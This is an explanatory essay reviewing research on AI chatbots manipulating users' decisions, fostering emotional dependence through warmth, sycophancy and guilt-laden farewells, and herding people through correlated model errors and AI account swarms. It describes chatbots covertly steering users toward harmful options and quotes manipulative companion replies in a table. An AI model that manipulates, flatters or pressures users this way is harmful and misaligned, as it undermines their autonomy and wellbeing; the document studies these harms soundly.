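Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, studied choices with a clearly harmful option. Each of their 233 participants worked through three imaginary problems with the help of GPT-4o. A participant might, for example, need a fitness tracker on a fixed budget. The best option met the stated needs, while the others were a probable scam, a model that cost too much, and a cheap one with a subscription that would make it cost more in the end. In the emotional scenarios, such as a quarrel with a close friend, the best option was to deal with the problem actively, and the harmful ones were avoidance, venting and self-blame.

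Participants rated the options, talked to the chatbot for at least ten turns and rated them again. A neutral version of the chatbot tried to help. A manipulative version had instructions to promote one harmful option and would earn 100 points if the participant chose it, 50 for another harmful option and nothing for the best. A third version had the same instructions plus a list of manipulation strategies from psychology.

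In the emotional scenarios, people shifted to a harmful option in 42.3% of cases with the manipulative chatbot and 12.8% with the neutral one. In the financial scenarios, the figures were 61.4% and 28.3%, although the paper's abstract gives 62.3% and 35.8%. The neutral chatbot moved people to the best financial option in 31.7% of cases, and the manipulative one in 5.3%. Most participants still described the manipulative chatbots as helpful.

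The list of strategies made almost no difference to how often people shifted to a harmful option. Sabour and colleagues conclude that a hidden objective is enough for manipulation, and that manipulating people with AI requires no special expertise. This slightly overstates the result, because even the version without the list was instructed to consider the user's emotions and vulnerabilities and received a profile of the user's personality. The experiment does show that a model with those instructions can find its own tactics.

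The tactic the chatbot with the list used most was making people feel good, which it did in 29.8% of replies about money and 45.8% of replies about personal problems. It used guilt in only 2.4% and 5.1% of these replies, respectively. If other models behave similarly, the Google DeepMind list omits one of the tactics they use most.

The problems were imaginary, so a participant who picked the scam lost nothing and may have been less careful than a real buyer. Sabour and colleagues acknowledge this and say they used imaginary problems to protect people from harm. For the same reason, they excluded anyone who reported a physical or mental health condition. The effect of manipulation could be larger in the general public, since the people they excluded may be the easiest to manipulate.

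### Whether the chatbots manipulated or merely persuaded

If a chatbot changes a person's mind about facial recognition by giving her a good argument, that is rational persuasion, even if the chatbot had a hidden goal. Akbulut and colleagues accept this, and they call their measure "persuasive efficacy" because it can't separate rational persuasion from manipulation. They also suggest that the chatbot may have done well in finance because a conversation helped people understand the task better than cards did. This explanation fits the strong results from the chatbot that wasn't told to manipulate. It also fits large studies of political persuasion in which factual arguments accounted for much of the effect.

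Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, dealt with this problem by giving people a choice with a right answer. Participants invested an amount *x* in every period through one of two providers whose funds tracked the same index. A provider took a fixed commission *β* from each payment and a share *α* of the final balance, so the investor ended up with

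(*x* − *β*)(1 − *α*)*G*

where *G* depends only on the index. Because *G* is the same for both providers, whichever one has the higher value of (*x* − *β*)(1 − *α*) pays more however the market moves.

Suppose provider A charges a commission of 2 and takes 6% at the end, while provider B charges 5 and takes 2%. Someone who invests 100 does better with B, getting 93.10*G* rather than 92.12*G*. Someone who invests 50 does better with A, getting 45.12*G* rather than 44.10*G*. The better provider is easy to compute but hard to see without doing the calculation, so advice can influence the choice.

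A chatbot based on GPT-5 mini raised the share of correct choices by 23.6 percentage points when it promoted the better provider, and lowered it by 29.3 points when it promoted the worse one. Taste and attitudes to risk can't explain the drop, because the worse provider pays less in every possible market. Telling people that the chatbot came from a bank with a financial interest in their choice didn't help. The chatbot must have misinformed these investors, confused them or led them to trust it too much. None of these is good argument, though giving a false figure would be deception rather than manipulation.

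In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested whether chatbots could influence people's choices of real products. They had 2,012 regular readers choose an e-book from a real Kindle catalogue, to receive after the study. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. With an ordinary search page that put sponsored books near the top, 22.4% of people chose one. With a chatbot that merely displayed them first, 26.8% did, which was not significantly more. When the chatbot was instructed to persuade people to choose sponsored books, 61.2% did, and only 22.3% of that group said they had noticed any bias.

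This is strong evidence that chatbots can steer real choices, but weaker evidence that people end up worse off, because a randomly chosen sponsored book may be as enjoyable as any other. Participants could swap their book for $1, and those the chatbot had persuaded kept theirs about as often as everyone else. When they learned which books were sponsored, about five percentage points fewer kept them. A few people evidently minded how they had come to choose the book, or trusted the choice less once they knew.

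The stakes in all these experiments were small. People may give in more easily over a dollar than over their savings, so the results may exaggerate the danger. They may also understate it, because real manipulators can spend months on one person and don't screen out the vulnerable. Akbulut and colleagues reply that researchers can't ethically cause serious harm in order to study it, and that small harms to individuals may become large ones across a society. This justifies the method, but the size of the effect on a decision like taking out a mortgage is still unknown.

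### Showing people the tactics

*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* tests an interface that points out manipulation as it happens, which could help if people often fail to notice it. In the experiment, 488 Americans asked for advice from a chatbot, based on Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, that was secretly steering them toward a harmful goal. For example, it might push someone who asked about managing money toward high-risk decisions. Each person sent seven to ten messages.

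About half the participants used an ordinary chat window. After the chatbot's third reply, the others saw a warning that it could be manipulative. From then on, a tag under each manipulative reply showed whether the pressure was emotional, cognitive or social. These participants could click to see the exact phrase, the tactic, how it might be affecting them and the hidden aim it might serve. They could also open a summary of the whole conversation.

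People who used the ordinary chat window moved 15.3 points toward the chatbot's goal on a 100-point scale, while people who saw the disclosures moved 3.3 points, or 78% less. Those who saw the disclosures also rated the chatbot as less ethical and its advice as more biased. Even so, they challenged the chatbot's motives in only 4.6% of their messages and carried on without resisting in 40.5%. People who carried on without resisting more often tended to move further toward the chatbot's goal.

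By comparison, a "Sponsored" label and an advance warning had little effect on book buyers in Salvi and colleagues' experiment. With them, 55.5% still chose a sponsored book, not significantly fewer than the 61.2% without them. Someone who knows that a book is sponsored may still think the chatbot's reasons for recommending it are sound. Explaining the tactic gives them grounds to doubt those reasons. The earlier experiment supports this interpretation, since the chatbot's influence fell by about half when people read its hidden instructions.

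But the two experiments differ in many other ways, and the interface's features were all tested together, so it's unclear which one worked. The warning alone may have produced most of the effect. Some participants may also have reported less change because the screen had just told them that the chatbot was manipulating them. And since every chatbot in the interface experiment was manipulative, the results don't show whether such an interface would make people distrust honest advice.

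The largest obstacle is detecting the tactics. The chatbot in the experiment planned each reply in advance, choosing at most one tactic and one hidden aim, and the interface took its labels from that plan. The researchers had first tried to identify tactics from the text alone. Two of them labelled 100 replies and agreed only moderately, scoring between 0.35 and 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A language model's agreement with them was between 0.01 and 0.11. Without a much better detector, the interface can protect people only from chatbots whose makers are willing to disclose the chatbots' instructions.

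## Conditioning and emotional dependence

A delivery app that shows a courier its worst shift when they are tired interferes with one decision. Its unpredictable bonuses condition the courier to check the app habitually.

The psychologist B. F. Skinner began studying conditioning in the 1930s with animals in a box. A rat that received food after pressing a lever pressed it more often. Skinner called any consequence with this effect a reinforcer. It can be something the animal wants, such as food, or the end of something unpleasant, such as an electric shock. Someone who opens a chatbot when she feels lonely may get both kinds of reinforcer, praise and relief from loneliness.

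In *Schedules of Reinforcement* (1957), Charles Ferster and Skinner compared different patterns of reward. Pigeons pecked fast and steadily when food came after an unpredictable number of pecks, and they kept going long after the food stopped. One explanation is that they couldn't easily tell it had stopped. A single failure is a clear sign of change if every peck has produced food, but if each peck has had a one in ten chance, twenty pecks in a row will all fail about 12% of the time even when nothing has changed (0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12). Skinner saw the same pattern in gambling.

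Conditioning can make someone dependent without a bad decision at any point, whereas manipulating a single choice requires interfering with how the person makes it. Roeingh (2026), in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, imagines a companion app that remembers a child was lonely yesterday, tells her it missed her, and invites her back whenever she feels misunderstood. A kind aunt might send the same messages, but after some months the child may take every upset to the app first. A parent who read any one conversation would find nothing wrong, and the child never agreed to form the habit, even though she agreed to each conversation.

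### How a product learns to bring people back

A company can make users emotionally dependent on its chatbot without anyone there intending to. Suppose it counts how many users return the next day. It gives half of them a slightly warmer chatbot, sees that more of this half come back, switches everyone to the warmer version, and then tries one that is warmer still. Meanwhile, a user who has quarrelled with her sister learns that the chatbot will take her side within seconds, while her friends take hours to reply and may not agree. She opens it sooner after the next quarrel, and her visit counts in favour of the warmer version. Training a model on users' approval can have the same result without any such test.

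Chatbots seem to be getting warmer. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had a language model rate 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 on how much they behaved like someone seeking a relationship. The average rating rose by about one point a year on a ten-point scale.

The usual comparison with slot machines is weaker, because slot machines pay out unpredictably, while a chatbot's comfort is nearly always available. In Skinner's experiments, habits built on reliable rewards faded fairly quickly once the rewards stopped. The main trials have varied the chatbot's warmth, voice or topics, but not how regularly it rewards people.

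Advertising lets a chatbot company earn money from each extra hour of conversation. Under a flat subscription, that hour uses computing power and brings in nothing that month, though it may help keep the subscriber. OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would introduce advertisements on ChatGPT's free tier. Goutbeek (2026) argues in *Who profits when AI earns your trust?* that advertising rewards companies for fostering attachment, which keeps people talking, draws out intimate details that advertisers value, and makes it harder to switch to a competitor. When OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o model, users who had bonded with it protested, and the company restored it within days. OpenAI has promised to label advertisements and keep them separate from the chatbot's answers, which addresses hidden advertising, but it still earns more from longer conversations.

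### Companion apps that resist a goodbye

People often say goodbye to a chatbot, so the app can detect that they are about to leave. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested how six popular companion apps responded. GPT-4o played the user and exchanged four messages with the companion before saying goodbye. The researchers collected 200 replies from each app and looked for emotional tactics that might keep someone there, such as guilt or hints of something left to say.

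They found such tactics in 59% of replies on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.ai and 13.5% on Chai, an average of 37.4%. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, used none, so a companion app can do without them. Advertising alone doesn't explain the ranking, because PolyBuzz and Talkie, which had the two highest rates, and Chai, which had the lowest of the five, all carried advertisements. On three of the apps, the researchers talked to randomly chosen popular characters, so some of the clinginess may have been part of a story.

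In one experiment, 1,161 adults talked to a chatbot for 15 minutes, said goodbye and got one of six replies. In another, 1,137 people only read a short exchange and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. The neutral reply differed slightly between the two experiments.

| Reply to the goodbye | Seconds stayed | Messages sent | Intention to quit (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A neutral farewell | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
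| "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing." | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| Pretending to grab the user's arm | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| "Wait, what? You're just going to leave? I didn't even get an answer!" | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already? We were just starting to get to know each other!" | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
| "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

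Replies hinting that the AI had one more thing to say kept people talking longest, and did not make them more likely to want to quit. A company that considered only its own figures would keep those replies and drop the ones that pleaded. Curiosity and anger explained much of the extra conversation, while guilt and enjoyment explained none of it. In a sample of people who answered a manipulative reply, about three quarters repeated that they wanted to leave.

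The experiment shows that a chatbot can delay someone's departure by a minute and a half, but the researchers didn't follow participants after that conversation to see whether they came back more often.

### Approval as a reward

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied affirmation, a reward that people may come back to AI systems for. The 11 language models they tested endorsed users' actions 49% more often than human advisers did. When members of a Reddit forum had agreed that someone was in the wrong, the models still took that person's side 51% of the time.

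They then had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025 preprint). One version had instructions to treat the person's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other to treat them as the opposite. People who talked to the supportive version rated themselves 25% more in the right, were 10% less willing to apologise or make amends, and rated themselves 13% more likely to use the chatbot again for similar questions. If the woman who quarrelled with her sister responds this way, she may put off making peace and so have more need of someone who takes her side.

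The experiment had no neutral chatbot, so some of the difference may come from people disliking the critical one. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, included a neutral chatbot and found smaller effects. Over three weeks, 1,364 people had either 12 conversations about personal problems with a chatbot or none. Afterwards, those with the sycophantic chatbot were less satisfied with their real social lives than those with the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). They spent just as much time with other people, and their mood was no different. In a separate experiment on conflicts, a single sycophantic conversation didn't make people blame the other person more.

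Ibrahim and colleagues' results support the worry that people will choose flattery. After 500 people tried unlabelled sycophantic, neutral and critical chatbots, 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. They tended to say that it understood them best, not that its advice was more useful. However, *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) reports that many ChatGPT users found flattery merely irritating, and that only about 1.4% of the discussion concerned addiction.

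### Whether people become dependent

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended topics. They measured dependence with a scale that covered distress at being apart from the chatbot and a feeling of needing it.

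People who used the chatbot more each day ended the month lonelier and more dependent on it, and they socialised less, even after the researchers adjusted for initial scores. But the researchers didn't assign the amount of use, so people who were becoming lonelier may have talked to the chatbot more. Average loneliness and socialising both fell slightly over the month, but the study had no group that used no chatbot, so the season could explain both changes.

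In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), people who used the engaging voice scored 0.11 points lower on dependence than text users, on a five-point scale, after the researchers adjusted for time spent. The adjustment makes this result hard to interpret, because people also talked to the engaging voice for longer, 6.2 minutes a day against 4.4 for text. Participants had to return every day and received $100 for completing the study, so their daily visits aren't evidence of a habit.

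Kirk and colleagues' trial comes closer to testing for conditioning. They trained a set of numbers that makes a model warmer when added to its internal activity and more distant when subtracted. For four weeks, 2,028 UK adults talked to one of five versions of the model every weekday. People found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Yet users of the warm versions reported about 6 points more sadness when conversations ended, and this difference grew over time. They also wanted AI companionship in future more than the other users did.

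Psychologists who study addiction distinguish liking something from wanting it, because people can go on wanting what they no longer enjoy. Kirk and colleagues classified 23% of participants as wanting the chatbot more while liking it less. This was one of four groups, so random variation could have produced a similar figure. The comparison between versions of the chatbot is better evidence. For every 23 people who talked to a warm version instead of a cold one, one more showed this pattern. The warm versions had no measurable effect on emotional or social health.

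Longer use of companion chatbots may be worse for users. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Those who stayed more involved with their chatbots had lower wellbeing, and spending less time with other people largely accounted for the link. The study can't show which came first; unhappy people may withdraw from others and then turn to a chatbot.

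In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one. The 14-day group became slightly less lonely, by a tenth of a standard deviation, and saw more people in person. But 84.4% of participants had used ChatGPT mainly for productivity, and some said they asked friends or colleagues for help instead during the break. A chatbot can therefore reduce users' contact with other people even if they don't crave its company, so loneliness among users doesn't prove that they are emotionally dependent on it.

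For someone with nobody to ask, a chatbot may be clearly better than nothing. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes research in which an AI companion relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube or writing in a journal, and about as much as talking to a stranger. College students who used a wellness companion for six weeks also reported better wellbeing than students without it. In another study, daily texting with a randomly chosen person helped more than texting with a chatbot, although the human pairs had met briefly beforehand. People with little human support have the most to gain from a chatbot, but *Self-Expansion Through AI* (2026) warns that heavy, emotionally dependent use can reverse the benefit, particularly for them.

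### When attachment becomes dependence

Sadness at losing a chatbot doesn't by itself show dependence, since people also mourn friends. Zarkos (2026), in *Protecting Youth Autonomy from Relational AI*, argues that protection becomes paternalistic when it treats every feeling of closeness to a chatbot as harm. A widower who tells a chatbot about his day and then goes to his chess club is attached to it. He would be dependent if he kept opening the app after he had stopped enjoying it, or skipped the club because he couldn't bear to log off.

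He might answer that he is happy with his habit. People use rewards to make themselves exercise or learn Spanish, and few would call them victims for it. On Frankfurt's account, his autonomy depends on whether he is content to be moved by the desire to open the app. Dworkin would add that his reflection on that desire must be free of manipulation.

However, using the chatbot may change how he judges it. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, the warm versions increased people's desire for AI companionship and moved their view of the chatbot 14 points from "tool" toward "friend". His approval still matters, since people also learn to value music by listening to it, but it would matter more if he had given it before the habit formed or gave it again after a break. Two weeks after Zhao and colleagues' experiment ended, people who had taken the long break reported a greater sense of autonomy than the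 others, though they had not when the break ended.

A Kantian would ask whether a user could agree to a method of influencing her if she knew how it worked. She could agree to a language app's streak, which openly counts her consecutive days of practice, but hardly to an AI companion that simulates suffering when she leaves, because that appeal to stay depends on her treating the suffering as real.

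Raz's condition of independence is harder for the language app to meet. Suppose that after a year the learner does the easiest lesson just before midnight to save her streak, and learns nothing. She may still be pleased with herself, but the habit now does more for the company's daily user count than for her Spanish. The defence works well when a habit serves an aim the person already had and she can drop the habit if she wants. It is much weaker when a company keeps adjusting the rewards to bring her back.

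### The KIDS Act and the problem of memory

Children have had less time to form aims of their own, which strengthens the case for protecting them. On 17 September 2026, the European Commission proposed the EU KIDS Act. Article 14 covers AI companions and general chatbots that minors can use. Providers would have to avoid features that simulate personal relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". They would also have to test their systems before release and, unless they are small firms, monitor them afterwards.

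This approach suits conditioning, because a provider would have to consider the combined effect of many conversations that are each harmless. But Roeingh points out that the article doesn't expressly cover model training, which can make a chatbot agreeable without anyone designing it that way. Providers would also have to predict dependence in children from very little evidence. Zarkos found nine sources with direct evidence on minors, and none was a long-term study of whether chatbots cause harm.

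Article 14 would also stop these chatbots from reusing what a minor told them in earlier conversations, unless an exception applies. According to Roeingh, the Commission reasons that memory lets a system accumulate sensitive information and reinforce harmful patterns. Memory can also make a chatbot seem more like a friend, but in Kirk and colleagues' study of adults it did so by only about 3 points and had no effect on emotional or social health. Even without memory, participants thought the warm versions knew them better than the cold ones did. Restricting memory may therefore protect children's privacy more than it prevents dependence.

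The restriction could also put a child in danger. Suppose a girl tells a chatbot one evening that she wants to die, and the next day asks for help with a farewell letter to a friend. A chatbot with no record of the first conversation might help her write it. Article 14 makes an exception for information necessary for safety, but a provider can't always tell in advance which remarks will matter. If it stores everything in case of danger, it builds the kind of archive the Commission wants to prevent. The provider could instead keep a brief record of the girl's disclosure and use it only to recognise danger and direct her to help, never to have the chatbot tell her that it missed her.

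## Herding: pushing many people the same way

Herding usually works through what other people do, whereas a companion app can condition a user who never meets another user. In 1992, economists working separately explained how herding can happen even among people who are thinking clearly. Abhijit Banerjee called it herd behaviour, and Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, described a "cascade", which begins when a person's best choice is to copy those who acted before her, whatever her own information suggests. A cascade can form without anyone planning or wanting it.

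In *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism*, Shoshana Zuboff uses "herding" to mean arranging people's surroundings to close off alternatives, which requires someone to do the arranging. One of her examples is Pokémon Go, a phone game in which players walk around real streets catching imaginary creatures. In an extract published by Nesta, she describes the "gentle herding" of players towards places to eat, drink and shop. The example fits her definition only loosely, because players could always walk past these places.

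The 2019 Guidelines do not specify which sense of "herd" applies. The wording fits Zuboff's sense better, because it says that AI systems should not herd people, and in a cascade nobody does the herding. The timing also suggests her sense. The English edition of her book came out in January 2019, between the draft and the final text, and the two verbs that the expert group added, "condition" and "herd", both name techniques in her account. This evidence is only circumstantial. The economists' sense also covers a danger that hers leaves out, that people can converge on a mistake without anyone steering them.

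### How careful people copy a mistake

Suppose the residents of an apartment block buy bicycle locks one after another. They can choose a red lock or a blue one, and thieves can open one of the two in seconds. At the start, each lock is equally likely to be the bad one. Each resident does some research, which points to the good lock 70% of the time. The residents don't discuss their research, but they can see in the bike shed which locks their neighbours bought.

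Anna buys first and chooses the red lock because her research favors it. Ben sees her lock and can work out what she found. If his research also favors red, he buys red. If it favors blue, the two findings cancel out and he tosses a coin. Suppose he buys red too, and then Carla's research favors blue.

Her finding cancels Anna's, which leaves Ben's purchase. He may have bought red because of the coin, so his purchase is weak evidence, but it still favours red. Once Anna has bought red, Ben buys red 85% of the time if red is the good lock (0.7 plus half of 0.3) and 65% of the time if it is the bad one (0.3 plus half of 0.7). Carla can therefore compare how likely everything she knows would be in each case:

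- if red is the good lock, 0.7 × 0.85 × 0.3 = 0.1785
- if blue is the good lock, 0.3 × 0.65 × 0.7 = 0.1365

Red is the better bet, at about 57%, so Carla should buy it against her own research. David, who comes next, knows that she would have bought red whatever she found, so he learns nothing from her choice of lock. He and everyone after him are in the same position as she was.

The first two residents both buy the good lock with probability 0.7 × 0.85 = 0.595, and both buy the bad one with probability 0.3 × 0.65 = 0.195. In the remaining 21% of cases they buy different locks, their choices cancel out, and the third resident is in the same position as the first. Eventually two matching choices start a cascade, and the chance that it favors the bad lock is 0.195 ÷ (0.195 + 0.595), or about 25%. A resident deciding alone would have a 30% chance of choosing the bad lock, so copying helps each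 of them a little, but nearly all of the block's research is wasted.

A cascade is also fragile. Someone who finds a hundred red locks in the shed should be only about 75% confident in them, because all but the first two are copies. If a magazine then published a test that favoured blue and was no more reliable than one resident's research, the next resident whose own research also favoured blue should buy blue. Bikhchandani and colleagues used this fragility to explain why fashions can collapse suddenly. They also showed that people eventually correct a mistaken start if they can see one another's information and not just their choices. In the bike shed, residents could share their information by writing what they had found on a sheet of paper.

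Neill's *Cascade Effects* describes how Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt produced cascades in a laboratory in 1997 by having people take turns guessing which urn a ball had come from. But Romano's *Informational cascades in financial economics* reports experiments in which flexible prices seemed to stop traders from herding. This is probably because each purchase raises the price, which makes copying a worse deal.

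### Ranking by popularity

Many websites put their users in Carla's position by showing what others chose but not why. The classic study is the Music Lab experiment, which Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts published in 2006. They offered 48 songs by unknown bands to more than 14,000 people. Some participants saw only the songs. The researchers divided the others among eight separate "worlds" and showed them how often people in their own world had downloaded each song.

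Different songs became hits in different worlds. One song came first in one world and 40th in another. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but the success of most others was hard to predict. The effect was stronger when the page listed the songs in order of popularity than when it scattered them across a grid.

The experiment shows that popularity rankings can herd people, though not that listeners reasoned as Carla did. Some probably just played whatever was at the top. The experiment also predates modern recommender systems, which personalise their rankings and so might create several smaller herds instead of one big one. These systems have a weakness that could preserve an item's lucky early lead. Items near the top get more clicks partly because of their position, and a system trained on clicks will count them as a sign of quality unless its developers correct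 for position.

### When everyone asks the same adviser

People can also make the same choice without seeing one another's choices, if they take advice from the same source. Suppose 101 residents vote on a lock for the bike shed. If each researches the question independently and is right 70% of the time, the majority is wrong only about once in 77,000 such votes, because at least 51 people must make the same mistake. If they all follow the advice of one chatbot that is right 70% of the time, each is as likely to be right as before, but the majority is wrong 30% of the time.

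Real groups never do as well as the ideal one. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) points out that majority voting works only if people do better than chance and their errors are not highly correlated, and that people who decide separately still tend to rely on similar information. A standard formula gives a rough idea of the loss. If *N* people's errors have an average correlation of *ρ*, they are worth about

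*N* ÷ (1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*)

independent people. With a correlation of 0.2, the 101 residents are worth about five, and a majority of five is wrong 16% of the time. That is still better than a chatbot that is wrong 30% of the time, but a chatbot that was right 90% of the time would beat them.

Language models' errors seem to be much more correlated than people's. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten copies of the same model were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. A prediction market of ten copies was right 67.6% of the time, no better than a single copy, which was right 70.2% of the time.

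Asking chatbots from different companies may not help much either. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) put 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with typically 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. By the formula above, the three models together are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones.

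This probably overstates how much the models share a bias, because Spiro measured errors against what actually happened. If three forecasters each correctly give an event a 10% chance and it happens, all three have the same large error. But Spiro also found that all three models tended to overestimate how likely events were, which is a shared bias.

There is good evidence that models share these errors, but their spread to human judgement is still a prediction. Spiro studied 179 Metaculus questions that were open when ChatGPT launched in November 2022. The site's forecasts moved towards the models' answers, but this was explained by both tending towards the truth. The study had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated. It also took its second reading from early February 2023 onwards, when many forecasters had barely begun to use ChatGPT and the three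 models it tested did not yet exist. Metaculus forecasters are also far more accurate than the models, so they have less reason than most people to copy the models' answers.

### Similar answers from different models

Many questions people ask chatbots have no single right answer, and the worry with these is that everyone gets the same ideas. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 100 open-ended requests to more than 70 language models. To score how similar two answers were, they used software that represents each answer's meaning as a list of numbers. The average similarity between answers from different models ranged from 71% to 82%. Two models from the same company produced an identical motto for a self-help page: "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

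A high similarity score is hard to interpret without a baseline. Jiang and colleagues reported that answers to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2, but said these were not a matched baseline. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter baseline, pairs of answers to the same request that express different ideas. Between 20% and 32% of those pairs scored above 0.8, the level the original study had treated as a sign of convergence. The original study's pairs passed that level two to three times as often, so some convergence remains, but much of the apparent similarity came from answering the same question.

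The best-known example in the dispute is a request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues saw two main groups of answers, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". When Schaeffer and colleagues labelled answers from 43 of the original models, they found a river in 90.2% and weaving in only 3.3%, along with many rarer images. This corrects the claim that there were two main groups, but the answers hardly look more varied. The river is one of the oldest human metaphors for time, so the models may be reproducing a common human choice. To find out, Schaeffer and colleagues tried collecting answers from people, but they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

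Studies that compare models with people suggest that models' answers vary less. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) reports that Wenger and Kenett found models' answers on standard creativity tasks to be more alike than people's, even after controlling for how the answers were structured. *Expressing Social Emotions* (2026) found the same pattern in answers about emotions, though a couple of models matched or exceeded human variety on friendly feelings when playing Mexican or Chilean characters.

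Models from different providers may be becoming more alike. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (Patel, Crossman and colleagues, 2026) compared 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026, counting only pairs from different providers. It measured the distance in meaning between two models' answers, where 0 means they are the same. On a test that asks for unusual uses of everyday objects, the average distance fell from about 0.50 among the earliest models to below 0.40 among the latest. On ordinary open-ended requests, it fell only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32. The study used one answer per model for each request, so it could not show how much each model's own answers vary.

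There is evidence that people's work becomes more alike when they use AI models. Patel and colleagues describe an experiment in which writers who received AI-generated ideas produced stories that judges rated as better written and more creative, but the stories were also more similar to one another. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026) cites similar results for brainstorming and essays. Each writer had a good reason to take the help, and the loss of variety is noticeable only when the stories are compared. These experiments do not show that a whole culture will become narrower over time, since people also get ideas from friends, books and their own lives.

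Companies could probably reduce the problem with little effort. Schaeffer and colleagues found that asking a model for an unexpected metaphor, or telling it to avoid the one most models would choose, made its answers more varied by their measures. With the most effective wordings, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers they could classify. But the number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly, and more answers were hard to classify.

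### Fabricated consensus

Carla's reasoning works only if Ben exists, and on an internet forum a lock manufacturer could invent him and nine of his neighbours. If ten independent people, each right 70% of the time, all recommended the red lock, a reader could be more than 99.9% sure that they were right. But if the manufacturer runs all ten accounts, their agreement gives the reader no evidence about the lock.

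Schroeder, Cha and colleagues warn in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2026) that AI will make this kind of fraud much harder to detect. A "swarm" is their term for a group of AI-controlled accounts that keep the same identities over time, pursue a shared goal and adapt to people's reactions with little human oversight. Investigators have usually caught fake accounts because the accounts behaved too much alike, for instance by posting the same text. A language model can give each account its own slang, opinions and posting hours. The accounts could join communities that disagree about most things and make one view seem popular in all of them.

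Parts of this have already happened. Fabricated images and videos appeared in the 2024 election campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States. A pro-Kremlin network has copied articles across hundreds of websites that few people visit, apparently so that AI companies will collect them as training data. In the secret Zurich experiment on Reddit, AI-written accounts took part in a real forum for months and changed some people's minds, although they did not pretend to be a crowd.

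Schroeder and colleagues predict that the larger harms, such as a manufactured majority that shifts public opinion, would occur mainly where platforms reward engagement over authenticity. Caution is sensible because in their own historical example, Russia's 2016 operation on Twitter, 1% of users saw 70% of the content and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues reply that the operation relied on people, who are expensive and slow to adjust their tactics. AI removes those limits, but a campaign that posts far more can still reach mostly people who already agree with it. Nobody has yet measured how a real AI swarm affects public opinion.

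Even a swarm that persuades no one could do damage once people learn about it. If any show of support might be fake, officials can dismiss a genuine protest as the work of bots, and readers lose a useful clue to what their neighbours think.

### Whether herding wrongs anyone when nobody lies

It is harder to say what is wrong when everyone follows the same honest source than when someone fabricates a consensus, which is deception. Suppose a hundred residents each ask a chatbot which lock to buy for their own bicycle, and the chatbot is right 70% of the time. Each resident has a 30% risk of getting the bad lock, the same as before, and nobody has lied to them or pressured them.

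The distribution of losses has changed. When the residents did their own research, about thirty of them usually had the bad lock. Now either none of them has it or, 30% of the time, all of them do. If the block's insurance can pay for thirty stolen bicycles but not a hundred, the residents are worse off as a group, even though none of them made a worse choice. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) attributes the general point to Kleinberg and Raghavan, who showed in 2021 that a shared scoring rule can look best to each person who uses it and still reduce overall welfare.

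Some of the harm may fall on people who never chose the shared source. If every employer in a town screens applications with the same software, an applicant it misjudges loses her chance at all of them, whereas separate recruiters would probably have made different mistakes. Similarly, if nearly everyone buys the lock that a chatbot recommends, shops may stop stocking the others, which leaves fewer choices even for customers who have never used a chatbot. Joseph Raz argues that autonomy requires an adequate range of options. On his account, enough losses like this would make people less autonomous even if no one had interfered with their thinking.

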